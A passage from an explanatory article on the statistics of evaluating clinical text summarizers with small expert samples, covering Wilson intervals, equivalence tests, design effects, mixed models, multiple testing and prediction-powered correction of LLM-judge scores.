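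The paper's comparison of judges includes 18 correlations for these patents. If each came from an independent random ranking, the chance of at least one perfect 1.0 would be 14%. The judges rated the same summaries, so their results aren't independent, but a single 1.0 among 18 results is much less impressive than a 1.0 from a study that tested only one judge.

With five systems, reversing one pair lowers the correlation from 1.0 to 0.8 and raises the p-value to 0.083, so the correlation is no longer significant. ROUGE-1 had a correlation of 0.8 with accuracy. The paper nevertheless lists no best conventional metric for patents and reports that the judges improved on conventional metrics by 1.00, as if those metrics had scored zero. The actual difference is 0.20, which corresponds to one reversed pair of systems.

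### Proportions and rare errors

The standard 95% interval for a proportion *p* among *n* summaries is *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*). It works poorly in small samples. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, these intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time with 100 items, and less often with fewer. If a study finds no errors, *p* is 0 and the interval has zero width, even though other summaries could still contain errors. Bootstrapping has the same problem, because every sample drawn from 30 error-free summaries is also error-free.

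Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval instead. With *z* = 1.96, its limits are

(*p* + *z*² ÷ 2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n* + *z*² ÷ 4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*² ÷ *n*)

| Result | Observed | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| Headache specialists who preferred the expert's summary | 26 of 50 | 39% to 65% |
| Hallucinations that the Moscow judges found | 2 of 9 | 6% to 55% |
| Errors in 30 clean summaries | 0 of 30 | 0% to 11% |
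| Errors in 300 clean summaries | 0 of 300 | 0% to 1.3% |

The interval for the headache specialists includes 50%, so the study can't show whether most specialists' choices would favour experts.

A hospital that finds no dangerous errors in 30 summaries can't rule out an error rate close to 10%. If one summary in ten contained such an error, the chance of drawing 30 clean ones would be 0.9³⁰, or 4%. As a rough rule, after *n* clean summaries, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*.

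Bowyer and colleagues also recommend a Bayesian method, which starts with an assumption about the error rate and updates it with the data. If every rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely at first, then after *S* errors in *N* summaries the rate follows a Beta(1 + *S*, 1 + *N* − *S*) distribution. With no errors in 30 summaries, the middle 95% of this distribution runs from 0.1% to 11%. In their main simulations, the researchers drew the true rates from the same uniform distribution that the method assumes, which gave it an advantage. When they tried other distributions, the Bayesian method generally did at least as well as the standard one.

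The Bayesian method can also estimate the probability that one system is better than another. If system P makes no errors in 30 summaries and Q makes three, the probability that P has the lower error rate is 94%. Fisher's exact test, a common significance test for such counts, gives a p-value of 0.24. Bowyer and colleagues found this kind of test overly cautious in small samples, but the 94% depends on the starting assumption. Neither figure measures how serious the three errors were.

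### Why a non-significant difference doesn't show equality

In the headache study, the experts' summaries averaged 8.14 for usefulness and Sonnet's averaged 7.34 (p = 0.057). *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* reports this as no significant difference, but the result does not establish that Sonnet's summaries were as useful as the experts'. If the p-value came from a paired t-test on the 50 evaluations, the 95% interval for the experts' lead runs from just below zero to about 1.6 points, so the data are compatible with either almost no difference or a large one.

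To show that two systems are about equally good, researchers need an equivalence test:

1. Before seeing the results, choose the largest difference that wouldn't matter in practice, such as half a point.
2. Test whether the true difference is below +0.5, and separately whether it is above −0.5.
3. Call the systems equivalent only if both tests are significant.

If each test uses a 5% level, this is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −0.5 and +0.5. The headache study's published p-values are enough to reconstruct these intervals.

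| Quality | Experts' lead over Sonnet | p-value | 90% interval (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.02 | 0.947 | −0.48 to 0.52 |
| Completeness | 0.46 | 0.130 | −0.04 to 0.96 |
| Usefulness | 0.80 | 0.057 | 0.11 to 1.49 |

None of the three differences is significant. For correctness, the study narrowly fails to show equivalence within half a point, though it would show equivalence within one point. For usefulness, it doesn't show equivalence within either margin. Even if experts and Sonnet were exactly equal on correctness, a study would need about 150 independent evaluations for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within half a point.

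Choosing the margin is a clinical decision, because a half-point difference may be trivial if it reflects a few repeated words but far too large if it reflects a wrong dose in one summary out of ten.

### Ratings that share a source or a rater

All these calculations treat the ratings as independent, but six summaries of one confusing record may all get low scores, and a strict doctor will mark every summary down. The design effect shows how much this matters. If a study has *m* ratings from each source and any two of them have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average grows by a factor of

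design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

The effective sample size is the number of ratings divided by this factor. For the 180 Moscow summaries, *m* is 6. If ρ is 0.3, the design effect is 2.5, and the summaries give as much information as 72 independent ones. The effective sample size would be 180 if ρ were 0 and 30 if ρ were 1.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested the formula on maths problems generated from templates. When 100 problems came from 100 templates, the score had an SD of 2.7 points across draws. When they came from ten templates, with ten variants of each, the SD was 9.2 points, and standard 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time. The correlation between variants was 0.74, so the design effect was 1 + 9 × 0.74, or 7.7, and the 100 problems gave about as much information as 13 independent ones.

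The usual remedy is to bootstrap whole sources instead of single problems, but this fails when there are few sources. With ten templates, the resulting intervals contained the true score 85% of the time. In a test on programming tasks, they contained it 53% of the time with two software projects and never with one. Qiu instead estimated ρ from earlier data and widened the standard intervals by the square root of the design effect. For ordinary accuracy scores, this raised the share of intervals containing the true score to between 93% and 98%. A hospital with summaries from only two departments could likewise use an estimate of ρ from an earlier, broader study.

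Comparing two systems on the same sources removes part of the problem, because the difficulty of a record that is hard for both cancels out when we subtract one score from the other. But the differences can be correlated too. The 50 headache evaluations came from ten specialists and ten questions, so each evaluation shared its rater with four others and its question with another four. A specialist who likes Sonnet's style may favour it every time, and an expert who wrote a poor summary will lose points in all five evaluations of it. If each kind of sharing produces a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.2 + 4 × 0.2, or 2.6. The 50 evaluations then carry about as much information as 19 independent ones, and the interval for usefulness widens to between −0.5 and 2.1.

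Ignoring this dependence also produces false discoveries. With a design effect of 2.6, a test that treats the ratings as independent would find a significant difference between two equal systems in about 22% of studies instead of 5%. *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021) surveyed how researchers analyse human ratings of summaries. Many papers either reported no significance test or used t-tests and analyses of variance that are unsuitable for grouped ratings. Some didn't give the number of raters.

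*How to Evaluate a Summarizer* suggests two solutions. Researchers can design the study so that they can average the ratings into independent values, or they can fit a mixed-effects model. A suitable model for summaries is

score = system's average + item effect + rater effect + rater's taste for the system + error

The item effect accounts for records that are hard for every system, and the rater effect accounts for strict and lenient doctors. The taste term accounts for doctors who like a particular system more than their colleagues do. Without it, the model corrects for strictness but still treats one doctor's repeated preference as many independent opinions. The model estimates how much each effect varies and uses those estimates to calculate the uncertainty in the difference between systems. With only a handful of raters, the estimate of how much taste varies will be very uncertain.

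### More items or more raters

Suppose a study can afford 120 paired ratings, in each of which a doctor scores both systems' summaries of one record. If *N* is the number of records and *R* the number of doctors, the variance of the average difference between the systems is

taste variance ÷ *R* + item variance ÷ *N* + error variance ÷ 120

The table assumes a taste variance of 0.1 and sets the other two variances to 1. All doctors share the work equally.

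| Design | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 120 records, one doctor for each, 2 doctors in total | 0.26 |
| 30 records, 4 doctors for each, 4 in total | 0.26 |
| 120 records, one doctor for each, 12 in total | 0.16 |

Spreading the ratings over more records helps, but ratings from two doctors still reflect only two people's preferences, however many records they read. The best design divides many records among many doctors. A few records should still go to two or more doctors to measure how well they agree.

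Experiments mostly support rating more items before collecting more ratings per item. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that, with the same number of ratings, rating a set of documents once gave more stable system rankings than rating half as many documents twice. In *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026), the task was to predict how a panel of annotators would label each item. Spreading a fixed number of labels across more items worked better than concentrating them on fewer at all 15 label budgets tested.

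Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, reached a different conclusion for another kind of comparison. They simulated two models that predict human ratings, such as how toxic a comment is, and measured each model's average distance from the mean human rating. With 1,000 items, detecting a significant difference on this measure required at least 25 raters per item, and for some budgets as many as 100 worked best. When they instead counted how often one model came closer than the other, adding items worked better than adding raters.

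The two conclusions are compatible because the ratings have different purposes. When researchers average doctors' scores across summaries, individual errors largely cancel out. But if a model or metric has to match the mean rating of each summary, noise in that rating looks like a mistake by the model or metric. Studies that test whether a metric can identify individual bad summaries therefore need more raters per summary than studies that rank systems.

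Homan and colleagues also treated every rating as if it came from a different person. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) accounted for raters who each rated many items and found that the required budget rose. The best number of raters per item increased from 40 to 100 in one collection and from 9 to 20 in another.

The Spearman–Brown formula gives the number of raters needed to judge a single summary with a chosen reliability. *PainterBench* (2026), a benchmark in which people rate drawings, uses a target of 0.75, which requires *k* = 3(1 − *r*) ÷ *r* raters, rounded up, where *r* is the reliability of one rater. For the clinical form by Croxford and colleagues, the same target requires two doctors for succinctness, four for accuracy and 15 for clarity, though paying 15 doctors to judge clarity would rarely be worthwhile.

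### Many tests in one study

A study that compares five metrics with expert scores for six qualities calculates 30 correlations. If none of the metrics were related to the experts' scores, on average 1.5 of the 30 correlations would still be significant at the 5% level. If the tests were also independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%.

The Bonferroni correction keeps this chance at or below 5% by dividing the significance level by the number of tests. The Moscow pilot's main table has six metrics and six criteria, so each of its 36 correlations would need a p-value below 0.0014. If the 180 summaries are independent, any correlation above about 0.24 passes, which includes 28 of the 36 but none of the six for hallucinations. If the study had in effect only 30 observations, a correlation would have to exceed 0.55, and only BERTScore's 0.57 for relevance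 would pass.

Picking the best of many metrics causes the same problem even without a significance test. Liu and colleagues compared 14 metrics on the 11 pairs of news systems that were closest in human score. SummaQA, which uses question answering, ordered nine of the 11 pairs correctly, more than any other metric. But a metric that ordered pairs at random would have a 3% chance of getting at least nine right, and with 14 such metrics, all independent, the chance that at least one would is 37%. SummaQA was also among the worst of the 14 at judging single summaries, with a correlation of 0.12, so Liu and colleagues' data give little reason to choose it for comparing similar systems.

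Testing whether a correlation differs from zero doesn't show which metric is better. In Moscow, BERTScore had a correlation of 0.57 with relevance and METEOR had 0.48. Comparing their separate confidence intervals isn't enough, because both metrics scored the same summaries and the same experts judged them. Deutsch and colleagues recommend a permutation test for this comparison:

1. Put both metrics' scores on the same scale.
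2. For each summary, swap the two metrics' scores with a probability of one half.
3. Recalculate the difference between the two correlations.
4. Repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of repetitions in which the difference is larger than the one actually observed.

To check the permutation test's power, they compared ROUGE-1 with a deliberately damaged version that used only some of each summary's words. The permutation test detected the damage more often than a paired bootstrap or Williams' test, which is popular in machine translation research. At the system level, the other two tests almost never detected it, so a study that used either could easily have concluded that the damaged metric was just as good.

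When Deutsch and colleagues applied the permutation test to real metrics, only BERTScore and a question-answering metric, QAEval, beat ROUGE in several settings. The results varied between two sets of human ratings of news summaries, so a metric that beats ROUGE on one set may not beat it on another. Researchers can reduce the number of tests by choosing one main metric and one main quality before collecting ratings, and reporting the other comparisons as exploratory.

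## Combining a small expert sample with many automatic scores

The average of thirty expert ratings has a wide margin of error. A computer can score thousands of summaries overnight, which makes the average score more precise, but the extra scores don't help if the metric favours the wrong system. Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, separated the error caused by having too few scores from the error caused by a biased metric. They defined a system's true quality as the average of infinitely many human ratings, so human ratings were unbiased by definition.

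### Why more automatic scores don't remove bias

For every pair of systems, Wei and Jia calculated how often a metric and the human ratings disagree about which system is better. They split this error into three parts:

error = *c*₀ × noise + bias + *c*₁ × variance

- Noise is the chance that a limited number of human ratings favours the wrong system.
- Bias is 1 if the metric would choose the wrong system even with unlimited summaries, and 0 if it would choose the right one.
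- Variance is the chance that the metric's choice on a limited set differs from its choice on an unlimited one.

The factor *c*₁ is 1 when the metric's long-run choice is right. It is −1 when that choice is wrong, because a chance deviation from a wrong choice gives the right one. The factor *c*₀ is close to 0 when the metric is little better than guessing.

The table gives averages over the 136 pairs formed by 17 systems in SummEval, the collection of news summaries.

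| | Total error | Noise term | Bias | Variance term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0 (assumed) | 4.6% |
| ROUGE | 29.6% | −0.6% | 29.4% | 0.8% |
| BERTScore | 33.0% | −0.4% | 33.8% | −0.4% |

Almost all of the metrics' error is bias, so running ROUGE on a million more articles would barely reduce it. Wei and Jia found that no metric came close to the experts' accuracy, regardless of the number of expert judgments. (An appendix gives ROUGE's error as 22%, not 29%, but the conclusion is the same.) In machine translation, by contrast, BERTScore's bias was only 8.6%, and comparing systems with it was as accurate as using 600 human judgments per system.

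The summarization result predates LLM judges, which have improved on it. In *LLM-ReSum*, the combined votes of three small LLM judges correlated much more strongly with ratings of factual accuracy across SummEval's systems than ROUGE-L did. If these correlations are Kendall coefficients, like the paper's patent figures, the judges ordered about 8% of pairs of systems incorrectly, compared with about 23% for ROUGE-L. But the same judges did much worse on long government reports. LLM judges have reduced the bias on short news articles, but anyone using them on other texts has to measure how much remains.

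### Correcting the automatic average

Prediction-powered inference uses a few expert ratings to estimate an automatic judge's bias and subtract it. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced the method in 2023, and *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) cites many later applications to AI evaluation. Suppose a judge scores 1,000 summaries from 1 to 5, and experts and the judge score 30 others, drawn at random from the same source.

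1. Average the judge's scores on the 1,000 summaries. Say this is 4.4.
2. On the other 30, subtract the judge's average from the experts'. If the experts average 3.9 and the judge 4.5, the gap is −0.6.
3. Add the gap to the first average. The corrected estimate is 4.4 − 0.6, or 3.8.

The judge's scores can be far too high without biasing this estimate if the 30 summaries are a random sample. If a researcher picks the 30 that look most interesting, the gap between the judge's scores and the expert ratings may not be the same for the rest.

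With *n* expert-rated summaries and *N* others, the variance of the estimate is

σ_J² ÷ *N* + (σ_E² + σ_J² − 2ρσ_Eσ_J) ÷ *n*

Here σ_E and σ_J are the standard deviations of the experts' and the judge's scores, and ρ is the correlation between them. The first term is small because *N* is large, but the second is small only if the judge's scores rise and fall with the experts'.

If expert ratings and automatic scores both have a standard deviation of 1, the 30 expert ratings alone have a standard error of 1 ÷ √30, or 0.183. With a correlation of 0.7 between the two, the corrected estimate has a variance of 0.001 + 0.6 ÷ 30 and a standard error of 0.145. With a correlation of 0.2, the standard error rises to 0.233, so adding the 1,000 automatic scores makes the estimate less precise than using the expert ratings alone. The automatic scores improve precision only when the correlation is above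 about 0.5.

A later version of the method, PPI++, avoids this loss by giving the judge a weight λ:

estimate = experts' average + λ × (judge's average on the 1,000 − judge's average on the 30)

With λ = 1, this is the three-step estimate above, and with λ = 0 it ignores the judge. The best weight is

λ = ρ × (σ_E ÷ σ_J) ÷ (1 + *n* ÷ *N*)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) notes that judges are known to avoid extreme categories. This reduces σ_J and increases the best weight. The results below are for equal spreads.

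| Correlation | Standard error, λ = 1 | Best λ | Standard error, best λ | Expert ratings needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.233 | 0.19 | 0.179 | 31 |
| 0.5 | 0.185 | 0.49 | 0.159 | 40 |
| 0.7 | 0.145 | 0.68 | 0.132 | 57 |
| 0.9 | 0.088 | 0.87 | 0.084 | 140 |

If automatic scores have a correlation of 0.2 with expert ratings, a thousand of them add as much precision as one extra expert rating. At a correlation of 0.7, they add as much as 27, but scoring a million summaries instead of a thousand would lower the standard error only from 0.132 to 0.130. Past a few hundred automatic scores, only more expert ratings or a better automatic judge will help much.

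### How good the judge has to be

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) gives a rule of thumb derived from simulations. The squared correlation between judge and experts should be at least 0.4 for the judge to be worthwhile, and below 0.2 the judge is too poor to use. Arawjo's software does not calculate a correction from fewer than 15 expert ratings.

Even the best metric in the Moscow pilot falls slightly short by this rule. BERTScore's Pearson correlation with relevance is 0.61, which gives a squared correlation of 0.37. Its rank correlation with hallucinations is 0.23, which gives only about 0.05, so any estimate of how often hallucinations occur would depend almost entirely on expert ratings.

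Thirty ratings also give only a rough estimate of the judge's quality. If the observed correlation is 0.7, the 95% interval runs from 0.45 to 0.85, and the squared correlation could range from 0.21 to 0.72. The researcher has to estimate the best weight from the same 30 ratings, which adds some uncertainty that the table leaves out. Arawjo developed a way to stabilize the weight for samples this small.

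Many researchers skip the correction and run significance tests on the judge's raw scores after reporting that it agrees well with people. In Arawjo's simulations, this produced false positives, and for many measures of agreement the risk was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". One likely reason is that a very consistent judge has little random error to mask a small bias. Suppose two systems are equally good, but the judge gives one of them an extra 0.1 points for its style. On 1,000 records, if the differences in the judge's scores have a standard deviation of 1, the test will find a significant difference about 88% of the time, even though such a small bias would hardly affect the judge's agreement with experts.

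To compare two systems, the researcher should therefore correct the difference between their scores. For each record, the researcher subtracts one system's score from the other's, once with the experts' scores and once with the judge's, and applies the same formulas to these differences. The relevant correlation is now between the two sets of differences. It may be lower than the correlation between single scores, because records that are hard for both systems no longer contribute to it.

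### An LLM judge for clinical summaries

Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, built automatic judges around the PDSQI-9, their scoring form for summaries of patients' notes. Like the doctors, the judges received the notes, the summary, the form and the specialty of the intended reader. The researchers used 160 of their 200 summaries for development and the other 40 for testing. They ran each judge seven times and compared its median scores with the seven doctors' median scores.

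The best judge was OpenAI's o3-mini with five worked examples in the prompt, which had an intraclass correlation of 0.818 with the doctors (95% interval 0.772 to 0.854). On a second task, with 31 lists of patients' diagnoses from another hospital's records, its correlation was 0.710. Each evaluation took 22 seconds and cost 5 cents, compared with 10 minutes and an estimated $50 for a doctor. At those rates, scoring 1,000 summaries once would cost about as much as one rating by a doctor.

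The 0.818 is less impressive than it looks because it is the reliability of an average of two sets of scores, the judge's and the doctors'. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the figure for a single set is 0.69, close to the alpha of 0.677 that the paper also reports. The interval is also too narrow for 40 summaries, which would give a range of about 0.66 to 0.90. Its width fits roughly 300 pairs of scores, so the coefficient apparently pools the different qualities on the form. Pooling can inflate agreement. If the doctors usually scored clarity higher than synthesis, a judge that gave every summary 5 for clarity and 3 for synthesis would agree with them to some extent, even though it gave every summary the same scores.

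This type of intraclass correlation also ignores constant differences between raters, and the judge typically gave the same score as the doctors or one point more. Prediction-powered inference would remove that upward bias from an average, but it wouldn't correct the individual scores, so it wouldn't help a hospital that approves each summary scoring 4 or higher.

Croxford and colleagues also replaced each doctor in turn with the judge and found no significant change in the agreement among the seven raters. This is weak evidence that the judge is equivalent to a doctor, since six of the seven raters stayed the same each time.

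### Validating a judge on expert ratings

Researchers should test a judge on ratings they did not use to write its prompt. Otherwise they may have tuned the prompt to the quirks of those summaries, which would make the measured gap between the judge's scores and the experts' ratings too small. All summaries of one patient's record should go into either the prompt-writing set or the test set, because a prompt tuned on one of them may also fit the others.

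With only 30 ratings, setting aside ten for tuning raises the standard error in the example from 0.132 to 0.161. Tuning would have to raise the correlation from 0.70 to 0.81 just to offset that increase. A better plan is to start from a published prompt, try it on summaries with planted errors, such as Candidate C with its temperature of 39.0 °C, and keep all 30 ratings for the test and the correction.

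Each quality needs its own test. In *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026) compared six open models with clinical experts at a German hospital. The table shows how far the scores from one of the better models were above or below the experts' scores on a five-point scale.

| Quality | Summaries of medical reports | Summaries of nursing notes |
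|---|---|---|
| Accurate | +0.66 | +0.56 |
| Thorough | −0.48 | −1.05 |
| Useful | +0.54 | −0.21 |

Applying a correction estimated for accuracy to thoroughness scores would make them worse, and a correction for usefulness estimated on reports would have the wrong sign for nursing notes. The gap between expert and automatic judgments also depends on who wrote the text. In a comparison of discharge summaries, experts preferred the human-written version in 84.6% of cases, while the automatic judge preferred it in 66.3%. A study that compares human-written summaries with model-written ones therefore needs a separate correction for each.

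Researchers can decide whether a judge's errors are acceptable by comparing them with the experts' own disagreements. They leave out one expert at a time and measure how far that expert and the judge each are from the median of the other experts. Pakull and colleagues used a similar benchmark. On the report summaries, the experts' average error was 0.53 points, and every judge did worse overall. On the nursing summaries, the experts' average error was 0.82 points, and most judges' errors were statistically indistinguishable from it.

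The experts' inconsistency also limits how highly a judge's scores can correlate with theirs. A single doctor's accuracy scores on the PDSQI-9 had a reliability of about 0.43, so even a judge that always gave the true score would have a correlation of only √0.43, or 0.66, with one doctor. A correlation of 0.6 with a single doctor may therefore be excellent, but the same correlation with the average of five doctors leaves more room for improvement because the average is more reliable.

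The test should include difficult cases, as Chehbouni and colleagues recommend. Borisov and colleagues found that judges had trouble with numbers and dates. One wrongly reported that a chest X-ray from 4 April 2025 was missing from a record. Another check missed an invented mention of alcohol abuse.

After any change to the judge's model or prompt, the researchers should have the judge score the same 30 summaries again and recalculate the gap. This takes little work because the expert ratings are still valid. Changes meant to improve the judge can make it less accurate. In the German study, adding detailed rules to the prompt increased the scoring error of all six models. If the system that writes the summaries changes, experts have to rate some of the new summaries, because the judge may respond differently to the new system's style.

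### A plan for 30 expert-rated items

Suppose a hospital wants to compare two systems on 1,000 patient records and can afford expert ratings for about 30 of them.

1. Choose one main quality, the smallest difference that matters, and a definition of a dangerous fault. Do this before anyone sees a score.
2. Draw 30 records at random, one per patient.
3. Divide them among six doctors, with six of the records going to two doctors each. Every doctor then reads six records and twelve summaries, which takes about two hours at ten minutes per summary. Hide the systems' names and the judge's scores.
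4. Ask the doctors for what software does worst: dangerous errors, with the passage in the record that disproves them, missing facts that the next doctor would need, and whether the summary is fit for use. Software can measure length and repetition.
5. Fix the judge's model and prompt, and score both systems' summaries of all 1,000 records. At 5 cents each, this costs $100.
6. Correct the difference between the systems separately for each quality. Where the squared correlation is below 0.2, use the doctors' ratings alone.
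7. Spend any remaining expert time on summaries that the judge flags as dangerous, and keep these ratings out of the averages.

If the score differences between the systems have a standard deviation of 1.2 points, and the automatic judge's differences correlate at 0.7 with the doctors', using the judge lowers the smallest reliably detectable difference from 0.61 points to about 0.44. That is a useful gain for $100, but not enough to distinguish two systems that differ by 0.2 points.

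The report should give the result from the doctors' ratings alone next to the corrected one, so readers can see what the judge contributed. It should also include the judge's uncorrected averages, its correlation with the doctors for each quality, the confidence intervals, and how closely the doctors agreed on the six shared records. Chehbouni and colleagues would also include when and why the researchers stopped adjusting the judge.

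Step 7 needs care because flagged summaries aren't a random sample. Suppose the judge flags 100 of 1,000 summaries. Doctors check 15 flagged summaries and 15 others, and find dangerous errors in 5 of the flagged ones and none of the others. Counting 5 of 30 would suggest an error rate of 17%. Weighting each group by its share of the 1,000 summaries gives 0.1 × 33% + 0.9 × 0%, or about 3%. Using earlier ratings to choose later summaries complicates the statistics further. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* notes that most versions of the correction assume summaries aren't chosen this way.

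### When automatic scores are enough

Developers can use automatic scores without new expert ratings as a warning that a change may have made summaries worse. A team can keep a fixed set of 200 records, summarise them again after every change to the system, and investigate if the scores fall. A false alarm takes only an hour of someone's time. The judge's bias largely cancels out because the records, the judge and most of the system stay the same. Pakull and colleagues likewise conclude that a biased judge may still rank versions of a model consistently in a fixed set-up, provided that developers report the bias.

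A rise in the scores is weaker evidence of a change in quality than a fall, especially if the developers have been adjusting the system to raise them. The scores are also a less reliable warning after a switch to a different model, whose style may change the judge's bias. The team should get new expert ratings before announcing that a new version is better.

Automatic scores fall short mainly when errors are rare and harmful. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Failures at Automating the Identification of Poor Quality Outputs*, Li, Wu and colleagues tested how well LLM judges find the bad summaries in SummEval. Experts rated only 9.6% of the summaries 3 or lower for consistency with the source, so a judge that approved everything would agree with them about 90% of the time. GPT-4 found 71% of these low-rated summaries, but 35% of the summaries it flagged were false alarms. It found just under half of the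 incoherent summaries. Combining three strong models helped only a little. These models are now old, but the study shows why overall agreement is the wrong measure for rare faults.

Newer results are mixed. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* reports that a jury of language models can replicate experts' fact-checking of clinical summaries, and proposes using the jury for continuous safety monitoring. In the German study, the most sensitive judge missed 10% of the major and critical errors in patient letters (95% interval 5% to 18%) and raised many false alarms.

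Such a judge is still useful for choosing which summaries experts should read. Suppose 20 of 1,000 summaries contain a dangerous error, and a judge flags 90% of those and 5% of the rest. It flags 67 summaries, 18 of which contain a dangerous error. A doctor who reads 30 of the flagged summaries will find about eight with dangerous errors, compared with fewer than one in 30 chosen at random from the full set. Szymanski and colleagues also describe automatic judgments as an early sign of where expert input may be needed.

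But two of the 933 summaries that the judge passed are dangerous, and a doctor who checks 30 of the 933 at random has only a 6% chance of finding either one.
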